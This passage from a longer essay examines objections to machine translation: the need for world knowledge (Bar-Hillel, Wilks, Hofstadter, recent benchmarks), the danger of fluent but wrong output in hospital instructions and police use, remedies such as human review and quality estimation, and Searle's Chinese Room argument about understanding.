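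Minsky later proposed storing knowledge in "frames", structures that describe a standard situation such as a children's birthday party. Wilks illustrates the idea with a story about a man in a supermarket who puts soap in his basket and a bar of chocolate in his pocket. At the cash desk he blushes and says that he didn't mean to take "it". If the target language has different genders for soap and chocolate, the translator must know which one he means. A program with a frame for shopping could work out that he means the chocolate, because customers do not normally put goods in their pockets.

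Wilks hoped that a program could translate with only partial knowledge of the world. His example was "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall." A Spanish translator has to choose between "varios", for the soldiers, and "varias", for the women. Grammar doesn't settle the choice, since both soldiers and women can fall. Wilks suggested a general rule that living things may well fall when something is fired at them, which favors "varias". The rule is useful even though it isn't always true. He reported that his program had used partial knowledge of this kind to resolve ambiguous words and pronouns when translating English into French.

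He also worked out on paper how such a program could deal with the box and the pen. Its dictionary would record that playpens normally contain children and that writing pens normally contain liquid. It would class children and boxes as objects, and liquids as substances. A box is therefore more like what a playpen contains, so the program would choose that meaning of "pen". An inkstand is also an object, so the method handles Bar-Hillel's variant.

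Wilks considered this a general solution, because he had not written any of the rules specially for the example. But a spring and an ink cartridge are also objects, so the program would wrongly interpret "pen" as a playpen in a sentence that said either was in the pen. Bar-Hillel had said of ad hoc solutions that their "futility would show itself in the next example", and the same is true of this more principled one. Wilks agreed with him that nobody could represent all the knowledge in the universe. He claimed only that a modest amount might relieve some of the most pressing difficulties.

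In her one-page *Note on the Inappropriateness of the Division Made by Bar-Hillel*, the computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones doubted Bar-Hillel's concession that a partnership between machine and post-editor would be much easier to achieve than full automation. Even in a partnership, the machine would have to handle words with several meanings. Its developers could restrict each word to a few meanings or ignore the problem, and she found both options unsatisfactory. She also did not think that a machine could simply take over the human's tasks one at a time. Each addition would probably force the developers to reorganize what they had already built, and they would need theory to do that.

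The Oak Ridge service is a good counterexample to her first point, since it ran for years on fairly simple rules, though only for specialists. TAUM-Aviation, whose output went to professional revisers, had the kind of trouble she expected, because words like "drain" made its dictionary too expensive.

### Hofstadter's tests of Google Translate

By 2018 Google Translate used neural networks, and some journalists were suggesting that human translators' jobs might be at risk. In *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had translated Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* into English verse, reported the results of testing the program on passages in French, German and Chinese.

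Hofstadter began with an English passage about a couple who have two of everything, including "his car and her car". French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so the program produced "sa voiture et sa voiture", which loses the contrast. His own translation added "à elle" and "à lui" to show whose car was whose. When he had the program translate that version back into English, both cars became "his own car".

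The German passage, about universities in Vienna after the First World War, described female scholars ("Wissenschaftlerinnen") as out of the question. Google Translate produced "scientists did not question anyway". Hofstadter took this as a failure of understanding, but it is weak evidence that translation requires knowledge of the world, because the ending "-innen" marks the scholars as women, which anyone can learn from a grammar book. A reader of the blog Language Log also noticed that Hofstadter's text had "frage", the noun in the phrase for "out of the question", with a small "f". This makes it look like a form of the verb "to ask", which may have caused the error.

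The Chinese passage came from a memoir by the playwright Yang Jiang. In the translation, her husband, who was supervising graduate students, became a graduate student himself. The program also translated the title of an aide to the emperor as "South study walking". Hofstadter had not known the title and learned its meaning by searching the web. Translators therefore need such knowledge but can look it up as they work, and a program that can search the web could do the same.

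Hofstadter called the practical usefulness of Google Translate "undeniable". He complained that it processed text without any ideas about the situations described, and he did not expect even much larger databases to change that. He thought machines might in principle be capable of understanding, but he believed they would translate admirably only when they were as full of ideas, emotions and experiences as people are, which he thought was extremely far off. In Quartz's *Q&A* (2017), an interview from the year before, he said a computer could not produce elegant or literary translations without that kind of thinking, because the world is far too complex.

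Victor Mair, a specialist in Chinese, answered Hofstadter in *Don't blame Google Translate* (Language Log, 2018). Mair wrote that nobody in their right mind would expect a machine to do as well as a skilled and creative translator, but that Google Translate was useful for getting the gist of a text in an unfamiliar language. Hofstadter had conceded nearly as much, so the two disagreed less than their titles suggest.

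But Mair's defense doesn't fit this passage very well. When he ran the passage through Google Translate again, the output still described the husband as a graduate student. Someone reading for the gist would have been wrong about who the husband was. One commenter looking for a restaurant in Taiwan could not tell from a translated review whether the reviewer recommended the place.

In *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018), the computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit objected to Hofstadter's standard, comparing him to someone who denies that airplanes fly because they do not flap their wings. He argued that a translation should be judged by its quality, not by whether the machine produced it as a person would. He added that he could translate a passage about war without having been in one.

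This is a good reply to the claim that a translator needs emotions and experiences. It does not refute Bar-Hillel, because someone who has never been to war has still read and heard a great deal about it. Shallit acknowledged that people draw on a vast store of common sense, and thought the real complaint was that Google Translate had no access to such a store or made little use of it.

### How current systems do on ambiguous sentences

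Researchers have since built tests around sentences like Bar-Hillel's. Davis (2016), in *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation*, suggested using "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" is the trophy, but if "large" is replaced with "small", "it" is the suitcase. A French translator has to choose between "il" for the trophy and "elle" for the suitcase. The choice depends on knowing that small things fit into large ones, as with the box and the pen. Word associations are unlikely to help, because ordinary text doesn't especially link "large" with trophies or "small" with suitcases.

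Jie He and colleagues (2020), in *The Box is in the Pen*, tested neural systems on Chinese sentences that take common sense to translate into English. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) gives examples. One Chinese verb means "eat" when its object is an apple and "destroy" when its object is an enemy division. Another example is a sentence that could mean a healthy doctor is performing surgery or undergoing it, and common sense favors performing it. The 2020 systems resolved 60.1 percent of the ambiguities correctly, where guessing would have given about 50 percent because each sentence came with one right and one wrong translation. They scored only 31 percent on a separate measure of how consistently they reasoned.

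Researchers have since given language models the same test. In *Evaluating o1-Like LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, did better on ambiguous words than GPT-4o, which answers directly. On the other two kinds of ambiguity, the models that answer directly did better. The reasoning models had too little context and tended to invent some. These results came from programs that estimate the overall quality of a translation, so they are not comparable with the 60.1 percent.

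Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, used a test in which each item has two English sentences, a French translation of the first, and two possible translations of the second, one right and one wrong. In one item, the first sentence mentions a river and the second is "It feels great to finally see it." The final "it" must be "la" if "river" was translated as the feminine "rivière", but "le" if it was translated as the masculine "fleuve". A second set of items tests whether the system translates a repeated word consistently, for example by using "attaque" for "attack" both times instead of switching to "assaut".

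| System | Pronouns | Word choice |
|---|---|---|
| System by the test's designers, 2018 | 72% | 57% |
| NLLB-200, an older kind of neural system | 64% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, simplest prompt | 90% | 94% |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 97% | 96% |

Guessing would again give 50 percent. The improvement is very large, and GPT-4o was no longer a new model in 2025. But most of these items require a system to keep track of the previous sentence, not to know much about rivers or attacks. The results are therefore better evidence that current systems can use Weaver's wider window than that they have the knowledge Bar-Hillel thought they would lack.

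A harder test, *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, September 2026), contains 3,456 examples in 109 languages from hundreds of contributors who were trying to make the leading systems fail. It includes an example only if at least eight of ten translations by different systems contained a specified error and a second contributor agreed that an expert could translate it correctly. One example is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for a nurse, "sestra", is feminine. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used it, although holders of a men's record must be men. A translator has to infer the nurses' sex here, whereas Hofstadter's passage stated the sexes of the couple.

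Zouhar and colleagues wrote rules for each example, such as a rule that the translation must not imply that the nurses are women. A language model then checked whether each translation followed them. On 911 of the most difficult written examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on about 44 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol on about 35 percent and Google Translate on about 3 percent. The contributors' own translations passed on 99 percent, but passing was a condition of entry.

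These figures greatly understate how well the systems translate ordinary text, because the contributors chose examples that the systems got wrong. A contributor needed about ten attempts on average to find a valid one. Some examples don't involve knowledge of the world, but require a pun or a German sentence without vowels. However, 946 of them contain words with several meanings, and many others involve customs or cultural references. For instance, Korean speakers may politely call an elderly stranger "grandmother". Most systems translated this literally, so a fruit seller appeared to be bargaining with a relative.

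When the researchers showed language models the rules before they translated, the average pass rate rose from 7 percent to 90 percent. When the models had to write their own rules first, it reached only 13 percent. The models could nearly always write an acceptable translation when told what to look out for, but they were much worse at identifying it themselves. The rise to 90 percent does not prove that they already had the knowledge, because many of the researchers' rules gave away the answer, for example by stating that "babka" means a pastry in a particular sentence.

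### Which premise failed

The premise that translators need knowledge of the world has held up well. Programs without that knowledge succeeded when something else made up for it, such as METEO's narrow subject or the expertise of the readers at Oak Ridge. No program that relied only on grammar or on counts of short word sequences came close to matching a qualified translator on unrestricted text.

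The objection's false premise is that a machine cannot have or imitate this knowledge. Bar-Hillel assumed that somebody would have to write the universal encyclopedia and give it to the machine. Developers of language models instead train them on enormous amounts of text written by people who know how big things are and which things fit inside others. Whether the result is real knowledge or a good imitation depends on what happens inside these systems, but a reader who needs to know where the toy box is can use a correct translation either way.

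Bar-Hillel had once considered something similar. In a passage that Macklovitch quotes, he recalled hoping that computers might partly make up for their lack of knowledge by exploiting the redundancy of texts better than human readers do. This hope has proved more accurate than his demonstration, but by 1962 he had given it up and was sure that the limits of such methods ruled out high-quality translation.

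Bar-Hillel's remark about inference has held up better than his point about the encyclopedia. He doubted that anyone could make a machine draw the inferences a person would draw in the same circumstances. Current systems often do, but the nurse mistranslations show that they still miss some inferences a translator would make at once. What matters now is how often they fail, and we can't determine that from Bar-Hillel's argument because he never estimated how common sentences requiring such inferences are.

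The success of language models is also awkward for defenders of translation without understanding. If these models translate "pen" correctly because they have learned facts about pens and boxes, that supports Bar-Hillel's view that such knowledge is necessary. The best evidence that useful translation is possible without it still comes from older, cruder systems, such as METEO and the one at Oak Ridge.

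## The objection that readers cannot see the errors

The scientists who read raw Russian–English output judged about a fifth of it unintelligible, so they at least knew which passages not to rely on. A fluent error, a mistranslation that reads naturally, gives no such warning. Critics can therefore object to machine translation even when most of it is correct:

1. A translation is useful only if its errors are rare, harmless or noticeable.
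2. A reader who doesn't know the source language cannot notice a fluent error.
3. In many important texts, fluent errors are neither rare nor harmless.

If all three are true, machine translation is not useful for those texts, at least for readers who have only the translation to rely on. How rare errors must be depends on the stakes, as in the earlier calculation of benefit, harm and cost. One error in a thousand sentences hardly matters in hotel reviews but may be too many in prescriptions.

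Some developers of machine translation wanted to give their programs a special dictionary for each subject, so that a Russian word in a chemistry paper would always receive its usual English equivalent in chemistry. Bar-Hillel warned in 1960 that the word would occasionally mean something else, and that the program would then produce a "meaningful but wrong translation". A post-editor would have no reason to correct it, because the English would make sense. He blamed the great effectiveness of these dictionaries, because people are less inclined to look for exceptions when the usual equivalent is almost always right.

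### Why better fluency can increase the danger

A more fluent system can make fewer errors and still mislead its readers more often. The numbers here are invented.

| Per 1,000 sentences | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Visibly garbled | 90 | 6 |
| Fluent but wrong | 10 | 24 |
| All errors | 100 | 30 |

The newer system makes 70 percent fewer errors, but a reader who ignores everything garbled will believe 24 false sentences from it, compared with 10 from the older system. If the newer system made 6 fluent errors instead of 24, it would be safer as well as more accurate. The total error rate doesn't show how many of the errors are fluent.

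Fluency may also change how much people trust what they read. In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) showed 89 American adults five machine translations of news passages, each followed by a human translation. For the fourth passage, one group read a good translation, another read a fluent one with the wrong meaning, and a third read an awkward one that kept more of the meaning. The awkward version reduced average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31, though trust recovered after the next good translation. The fluent but misleading version reduced trust by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that read a good translation.

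Trust in the misleading passage itself did not fall after participants read the human translation. Martindale and Carpuat did not check whether participants understood the human version, so some may never have realized that the machine translation had misled them. The experiment was also a small pilot with one misleading passage, and the answers had no consequences.

In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington used translations to help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps and find something she had lost. They read four of her messages with English translations, rated each translation and chose which of two pictures showed the place she meant. In one message, she said she had stepped on letters in many languages, which were on the floor near an elevator. The faulty translation began "Write letters", which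 suggested a wall where visitors had stuck handwritten notes.

Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed errors of every type. Those who knew some Spanish noticed awkward English but not wrong meanings, and those who knew none noticed neither. Misleading translations led people with little or no Spanish to choose the wrong picture more often, but did not make them less confident. Xiao and colleagues conclude that these visitors relied on the translations because they didn't know how to check them or what else to do, not because they especially believed them.

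The two experiments differ on awkward translations, perhaps because Martindale and Carpuat's example was so garbled that half of its otherwise careful readers misunderstood it. In the museum, an awkward translation might contain just one odd phrase, such as "bristle instrument" for a stringed instrument. The two experiments agree on fluent errors, and they support the second premise.

### Errors in hospital instructions

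Patients leaving a hospital receive written instructions about medicines, warning signs and appointments. Researchers have studied machine translation of these instructions in some detail, because a mistranslation that reads fluently can harm a patient.

In *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations* (2019), Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues used Google Translate to put 100 sets of emergency department instructions into Spanish and Chinese. Bilingual translators then translated the results back into English, and clinicians compared these with the originals. Of the 647 sentences, 92 percent were accurate in Spanish and 81 percent in Chinese. The clinicians thought that 2 percent of the Spanish sentences and 8 percent of the Chinese ones could cause significant harm.

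One sentence in English was for a patient to "hold the kidney medicine" until speaking to a kidney doctor, which in medical English means to stop taking it. The Spanish translation meant to keep the medicine, and the Chinese translation meant to keep taking it. The clinicians rated both errors as life-threatening, and nothing in either translation would have made a patient suspicious.

Patients receive whole documents, so the percentage of sentences with errors understates their risk. The instructions Khoong and colleagues studied averaged about 6.5 sentences. If the potentially harmful errors, found in 2.3 percent of Spanish sentences, fell at random, about 14 percent of Spanish documents would contain at least one (1 − (1 − 0.023)^6.5). The same calculation gives about 41 percent for Chinese.

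Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, asked 20 native speakers of seven languages to explain translations of 20 common instructions. The translations kept the meaning in 94 percent of cases in Spanish, 67.5 percent in Farsi and 55 percent in Armenian, although only two people judged the Armenian. One Armenian translation told patients to take an "anti-tank missile" for pain instead of ibuprofen. This error is less dangerous than the one about the kidney medicine, because no patient could follow it.

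Language models have since done better in some languages. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, found that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate both translated at least 90 percent of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese but did less well in Russian. Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, had Claude Sonnet 3.5 translate 100 real documents. Two doctors and two medical interpreters rated the translations 4.8 to 5 out of 5 on average. One reviewer objected to a word for "concussion", but this was a difference in regional usage.

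That is a very good result, but a sample of 100 documents is too small to show that serious errors are extremely rare. Even if 3 percent of all documents contained a serious error, a random sample of 100 would have about a 5 percent chance of including none. The test also covered only Spanish.

Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) tested Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese translations in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*. Professional translators found potentially harmful errors in the output of Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate but none in ChatGPT-4's. The study used only four short sets of instructions, so it is weak evidence about which system is safest.

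*Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4o with professional translators on 20 texts in six languages. Linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated the two about equally in Spanish and Bengali. In Armenian, they gave ChatGPT-4o an average of 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality and the professionals 3.6. Developers have since replaced the models in these studies, so current error rates are probably lower.

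### Human translators make mistakes too

Defenders can reply that professional translators also make fluent errors, which patients are no better at noticing. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) provides an unusually direct comparison. Professionals and a Microsoft neural system each translated 34 documents from Seattle Children's Hospital. The hospital had chosen this system over a language model partly because its staff feared a language model might invent things. Other translators scored both versions without being told which was which.

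The documents contained 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words each. The table shows the share of sections, and of whole documents, with at least one error serious enough to delay or impair care, or to harm the patient.

| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, human | Documents, machine | Documents, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
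| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The difference between 24 and 12 percent for Spanish documents could easily be due to chance, since it was only eight documents against four. Professionals made serious errors in more than half of the Chinese documents, so nobody can reasonably require a translation to be free of them. The defenders' reply works fairly well for Spanish but fails completely for Somali, because a patient given the Somali machine translation would almost certainly receive a serious error.

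Comparing error rates also leaves out how the errors are distributed. A tired translator may misread "hold" once, whereas a hospital's program may make the same mistake for every patient who receives that sentence. But once someone discovers the mistake, the hospital can look for every copy of it.

Many patients would not get a professional translation if machine translation were unavailable. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8 percent of patients who preferred another language received written instructions in it. According to Martos and colleagues, professional translation commonly takes several days, by which time the patient has gone home. But Taira and colleagues recommend giving these patients the English text, having an interpreter explain it by telephone, and asking them to repeat what they have understood. A machine translation may be worse than ten minutes with an interpreter,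 even if it seems better than an English page the patient cannot read.

### Languages that the systems translate badly

A translation app shows the same kind of box, filled with equally confident-sounding text, whether the language is Spanish or Somali. The people most affected by differences in quality therefore have trouble noticing them.

Poor translation into a language is usually caused by a shortage of text to train on, but the amount of text doesn't reliably predict quality. Brewster and colleagues note that researchers have usually counted Bengali among the languages with little digital text, yet ChatGPT-4o matched professional translators in Bengali. It did less well in Chinese, which has an enormous amount of digital text. A hospital therefore has to test each language separately.

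An older independent test, Teach You Backwards' *Into the Black Box of Google Translate*, covered all 108 languages that Google then offered. Google's translations from English conveyed the main idea more than half the time in only 36 of them. Google Translate has changed a lot since then, so these figures are not a sound basis for judging it now.

More recently, *ChiKhaPo* (Chang and Bafna, 2025) used word lists for more than 2,700 languages to test how well language models translate single words into and out of English. Six leading models of the time did poorly. A word is sometimes harder to translate in isolation than in a sentence, but scores on single words correlated with scores on whole sentences. A model that cannot translate a language's individual words is unlikely to translate a medicine leaflet into that language safely.

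### Police, courts and regulators

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook mistranslated his post. According to the headline of a report in the newspaper *Haaretz*, which Martindale and Carpuat cite, Facebook's program had turned "Good morning" into "Attack them". An officer who read Arabic could have spotted the mistake at once, but anyone else would have seen only a clearly worded threat.

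In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a Kansas state trooper used Google Translate to ask a driver who spoke little English for permission to search his car. The program produced a fluent but wrong translation, "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which is closer to "Can I look for the car?" The driver appeared to agree, and the trooper found drugs. A federal judge excluded them as evidence because the government had not shown that the driver understood what he was agreeing to. The judge also did not accept the trooper's good-faith reliance on the program as an excuse.

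The trooper knew what he meant to ask but could not read the translation, so he was no better able to notice the error than a patient with a mistranslated leaflet. The court protected the driver by making the police bear the consequences of the mistake, but a ruling cannot undo the harm to a patient who has taken the wrong dose.

American health care has an explicit rule. Under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, hospitals and other providers that receive federal money may use machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review it in three situations:

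- The text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Most discharge instructions meet at least one of these conditions. eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* shows the requirement still in force as of July 20, 2026. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* reports that when the US health department proposed the requirement, it argued that translation technology had improved but that every study it had reviewed showed unacceptable error rates. That is still a fair summary for Somali but no longer for Spanish, and the rule does not distinguish between languages.

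Enforcement of the wider law has weakened. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new rule under Title VI, an older civil rights law. HHS will no longer treat a policy as discriminatory merely because it harms one group more than others. Patients can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination, as the National Health Law Program's *Title VI and Section 1557 Language Access Requirements* (2025) explains. Title VI should therefore be harder to use against a hospital whose translations are bad through carelessness. But the Section 1557 regulation explicitly states the duty to have machine translations reviewed, so that duty does not depend on proof of unequal harm.

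### Human review

The most obvious remedy is human correction, which the rule requires. In Brewster and colleagues' comparison, professional linguists also corrected ChatGPT-4o's output. Evaluators preferred the corrected version in 46.5 percent of cases and the purely human one in 28.4 percent. Correcting took an average of 7.1 minutes per text, compared with 16.8 for translating from scratch. Kay's argument that an editor saves little time with a fairly accurate program no longer holds for short texts like these.

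The averages obscure a difference between languages, however. ChatGPT-4o was poor in both Armenian and Somali, but the linguists corrected its output differently. Armenian linguists spent 11.2 minutes correcting each text, nearly as long as the 13 minutes it took to translate one, and evaluators rated the result above the professional translation. Somali linguists spent only 3.9 minutes correcting each text, against 21 translating one, and their corrected versions were rated below the professional translations for accuracy and fluency. They may have trusted the output too much and corrected too little. The study was not designed to test this explanation, but Bar-Hillel feared this would happen with sentences that looked right.

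Human review also requires a qualified person to be available when the patient leaves. This is hardest to arrange for less common languages, which are often the ones the machine translates worst.

### Automatic warnings

A program can also estimate the quality of a translation without a correct version to compare it with, which is called quality estimation. Developers train the program on translations that people have scored, and it learns to predict a score for a new translation or mark the words most likely to be wrong.

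In a hypothetical text of 1,000 translated sentences, 20 contain a dangerous error. A quality estimation program flags 80 percent of these, along with 5 percent of the 980 safe sentences. The reader gets 16 correct warnings and 49 false ones, and four dangerous sentences go unflagged. A reader who relies only on unflagged sentences reduces the risk of a dangerous error in each sentence from 2 percent to about 0.4 percent.

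Now suppose a better translation system makes only two dangerous errors in 1,000 sentences. The same quality estimation program would give about 50 false warnings and only one or two justified ones, and readers would soon learn to ignore it. Warnings therefore have to become more accurate as translation improves.

Developers could instead hide doubtful passages, but people may prefer a warning. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (2025) cites earlier research in which people disliked having possibly faulty translations withheld.

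### Back-translation and questions

Someone who has an English message translated into Chinese can check the translation by having it translated back into English and comparing the result with the original. Mehandru and colleagues tested both this method, called back-translation, and quality estimation with physicians in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (2023). Quality estimation helped the physicians decide when to rely on a translation, but back-translation was better at revealing critical errors.

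Back-translation can also raise false alarms. A translator put Nelson Mandela's advice to "lead from the back" into Japanese, and Google Translate introduced an error by translating the Japanese back as "teach you backwards". More dangerously, back-translation can hide real errors. If a program translates "hold the medicine", meaning stop taking it for now, with a Spanish verb that means "keep", and then translates that verb back as "hold", the doctor will see the original sentence and assume that the Spanish is correct.

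Back-translation is also of little use to the recipient. A doctor can compare the original English with the back-translation, but the patient receives the Chinese translation and cannot read either English text.

Questions can reveal a change in meaning that similar wording hides. A program might ask, "Should the patient take the medicine before seeing the doctor?" and answer once from the original and once from the translation. If the answers differ, something has gone wrong. Xiao and colleagues report that such questions have helped people decide whether a translation is safe to share, but that nobody yet knows whether they also help readers draw the right conclusions from a text. The method fails if the checking program misunderstands an instruction to "hold" the medicine in the same way as the translating program, because both answers will then be yes.

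### Does knowing when to doubt require understanding?

A human translator who is unsure what "hold" means can ask the doctor. A program can do the same only if it can detect which of its translations are doubtful. METEO did this without understanding the weather, by passing sentences that did not fit its dictionary or grammar to human translators. But it could detect only sentences it was unable to process, and fluent errors usually occur in sentences that the program has processed without difficulty.

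Statistical programs can indicate uncertainty by reporting a confidence for each translation. In the earlier example, "on the bank", the program gave the French for a riverbank a product of 0.00006 and the French for a financial institution 0.000018. If these are the only candidates, its confidence in the riverbank translation is 0.00006/0.000078, or about 77 percent.

Such confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the program is right. For example, about 77 percent of the choices made with 77 percent confidence should be correct. A program can achieve this by counting, without knowing what a bank is. But calibration alone doesn't help a reader much. The program was wrong about the sentence on a tax on the bank, yet it was just as confident there. If 2 percent of a system's sentences are wrong and it reports 98 percent confidence in every sentence, it is perfectly calibrated but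 gives no hint of where the errors are.

A useful warning system must also give lower confidence to the sentences that are wrong, which often takes the same knowledge as translating them correctly. To suspect that "hold the kidney medicine" might mean "stop taking it", a program needs some information about how doctors use "hold". The language models in Zouhar and colleagues' benchmark had similar trouble working out on their own what to watch for.

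Confidence also does not reflect how much an error would matter. A translator who is 95 percent sure of a dose may still check it, because she knows what the wrong dose could do. A program can follow a rule that sends every sentence about medicines to a person, whatever its confidence. It can do this without understanding medicine because the person who wrote the rule understood it.

The machine can therefore hand over doubtful sentences without understanding them, as long as someone has tested its confidence scores on similar texts in the same language. Scores that are reliable in Spanish may be useless in Somali, and only people who know Somali can check whether they are. The broadest set of translation tests that Chang and Bafna knew of covered 212 of the more than 3,800 written languages.

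## How tests of usefulness differ from tests of understanding

Researchers can test whether a program's translations of medicine leaflets mislead Somali patients without deciding whether the program understands Somali. They use other tests for understanding, and they disagree about the results, partly because they mean different things by "understanding".

### Four accounts of understanding

Understanding the instruction "Hold the kidney medicine until you have spoken to the kidney doctor" may require only certain abilities. A person who understands it can tell the patient whether to take tonight's pill, can rephrase the instruction, and would notice if the next line contradicted it. In 1971, Bar-Hillel described understanding a text in much this way, as being able to tell which statements, questions and commands its author intended. He added that a full understanding also requires considering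 who wrote the text, for whom, when and where, and what the author expected readers to know already.

Other researchers look for an internal model that represents the patient, the medicine and the act of stopping. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, distinguish a weak and a strong sense of having a world model. A system has one in the weak sense if researchers can infer the state of the world from its internal activity. In the strong sense, the model must also be coherent, influence what the system does, and carry over to new situations.

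A program might have an excellent internal model of kidneys and pills without any contact with either. Some philosophers therefore hold that understanding requires grounding, a connection between words and things. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system that defines its symbols only by other symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. On this account, at least some words have to connect with seeing, handling or doing something.

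The most demanding account of understanding requires thoughts that are really about the medicine. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality, and some think it requires consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that people who reject this link can hold that a program might understand language without being conscious, or that a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding language.

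A hospital interpreter meets all four standards, so people who talk about interpreters seldom need to choose among them, but a machine may meet one standard and fail another.

### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument that computers do not understand language comes from the philosopher John Searle. Roger Schank's group at Yale had written programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, such a program could answer no, although the story doesn't say so, because it contained information about what normally happens in restaurants. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined doing the program's work himself:

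1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing.
2. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch by shape alone.
3. He receives a third batch, with further rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to pass out of the room in response.
4. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he passes out answers, and the rules a program. He knows none of this.
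5. With practice and better rules, his answers become indistinguishable from those of a native speaker.
6. He also answers questions in English about English stories.

In his Chinese room thought experiment, Searle answers questions about English stories, which he understands, and about Chinese stories by following a program's instructions. An outside reader would find both sets of answers equally good. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, because he has everything the program could give a computer and still understands no Chinese.

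Searle's "Minds, Brains, and Programs" argues against what he called strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and that its program explains how people understand. In that article, he did not object to weak AI, which treats the computer as a powerful tool for studying the mind. Sellers of translation software don't need to claim even that much, since customers don't expect it to teach them anything about the mind.

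According to the systems reply, Searle is part of a system that includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize everything and do the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, yet he still wouldn't know which symbol meant "hamburger". He added that if an input, an output and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand too.

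The philosopher David Cole objected to this answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Suppose people outside ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies will not give Searle's height or describe his breakfast. If anyone understands these questions, it is somebody other than Searle, so his conclusion doesn't follow from his own failure to understand. But Cole's point is not evidence that anything in the room understands.

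Defenders of the robot reply accept that a computer shut in a room cannot understand Chinese. They propose putting it in a robot with a camera and arms, so that it can learn what hamburgers are by seeing and handling them. Searle imagined himself in the computer's place and replied that the camera would only send him more symbols. He could move the robot's legs without knowing it had any. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a man inside a robot's head may be the wrong kind of connection between symbols and the world. Another kind might work, though Fodor admitted that nobody knew which.

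### Why the argument leaves usefulness untouched

Suppose the rules in Searle's Chinese room turn Chinese into Hungarian, and the man inside knows neither language. A patient in Budapest receives a translated leaflet with the correct dose. It doesn't follow from Searle's argument that the dose is wrong or that the patient should have gone without the leaflet.

Searle's Chinese room argument depends on the output being excellent. If the room gave poor answers, nobody would be tempted to say that it understood Chinese. But defenders of machine translation cannot use the room as evidence that rules can produce such output, because Searle assumed that they could. The only way to find out how good a real system's output is is to build the system and test it.

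Before Searle, the Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich imagined people carrying out a program they didn't understand. In his 1961 story, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours, doing small calculations on binary numbers and passing on the results. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The main character concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking. The method isn't useful either, but that is because one sentence takes 5,600 hours of work, not because the students don't know Portuguese.

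Wilks called IBM's statistical system a "French Room", after Searle's Chinese Room. IBM's researchers were proud that they did not even need French speakers, and nothing in the system indicated that the language was French. The label fits the method, because the program treated words as symbols to count, but it fits the results less well, since the purely statistical system failed on most sentences and the answers in Searle's room are perfect.

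Wilks and Searle were also concerned with different defects. Wilks expected the quality of IBM's translations to level off because the system lacked knowledge that affects translation, such as the knowledge that people who have been shot at may fall. Searle's room lacks understanding, but this has no effect on its answers, because he specified that they would be as good as a native speaker's. A defect that never changes the output cannot make a translation less accurate, though it may still matter for other reasons, such as whether a machine can take responsibility for what it produces.

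*Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) suggests that neural translation has partly turned the Chinese Room into reality, because a machine that only manipulates symbols can translate indistinguishably from a human speaker. That overstated what systems could do in 2019, as Hofstadter's tests of Google Translate had shown. The claim is closer to the truth today for languages such as Spanish, provided that these systems only manipulate symbols.

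### Tests of understanding

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a computer should count as intelligent if it could pass for a person in a typed conversation. The Turing test measures only ability, regardless of what produces it. Searle's room directly challenges the test, because Searle would pass in both English and Chinese but understands only English.

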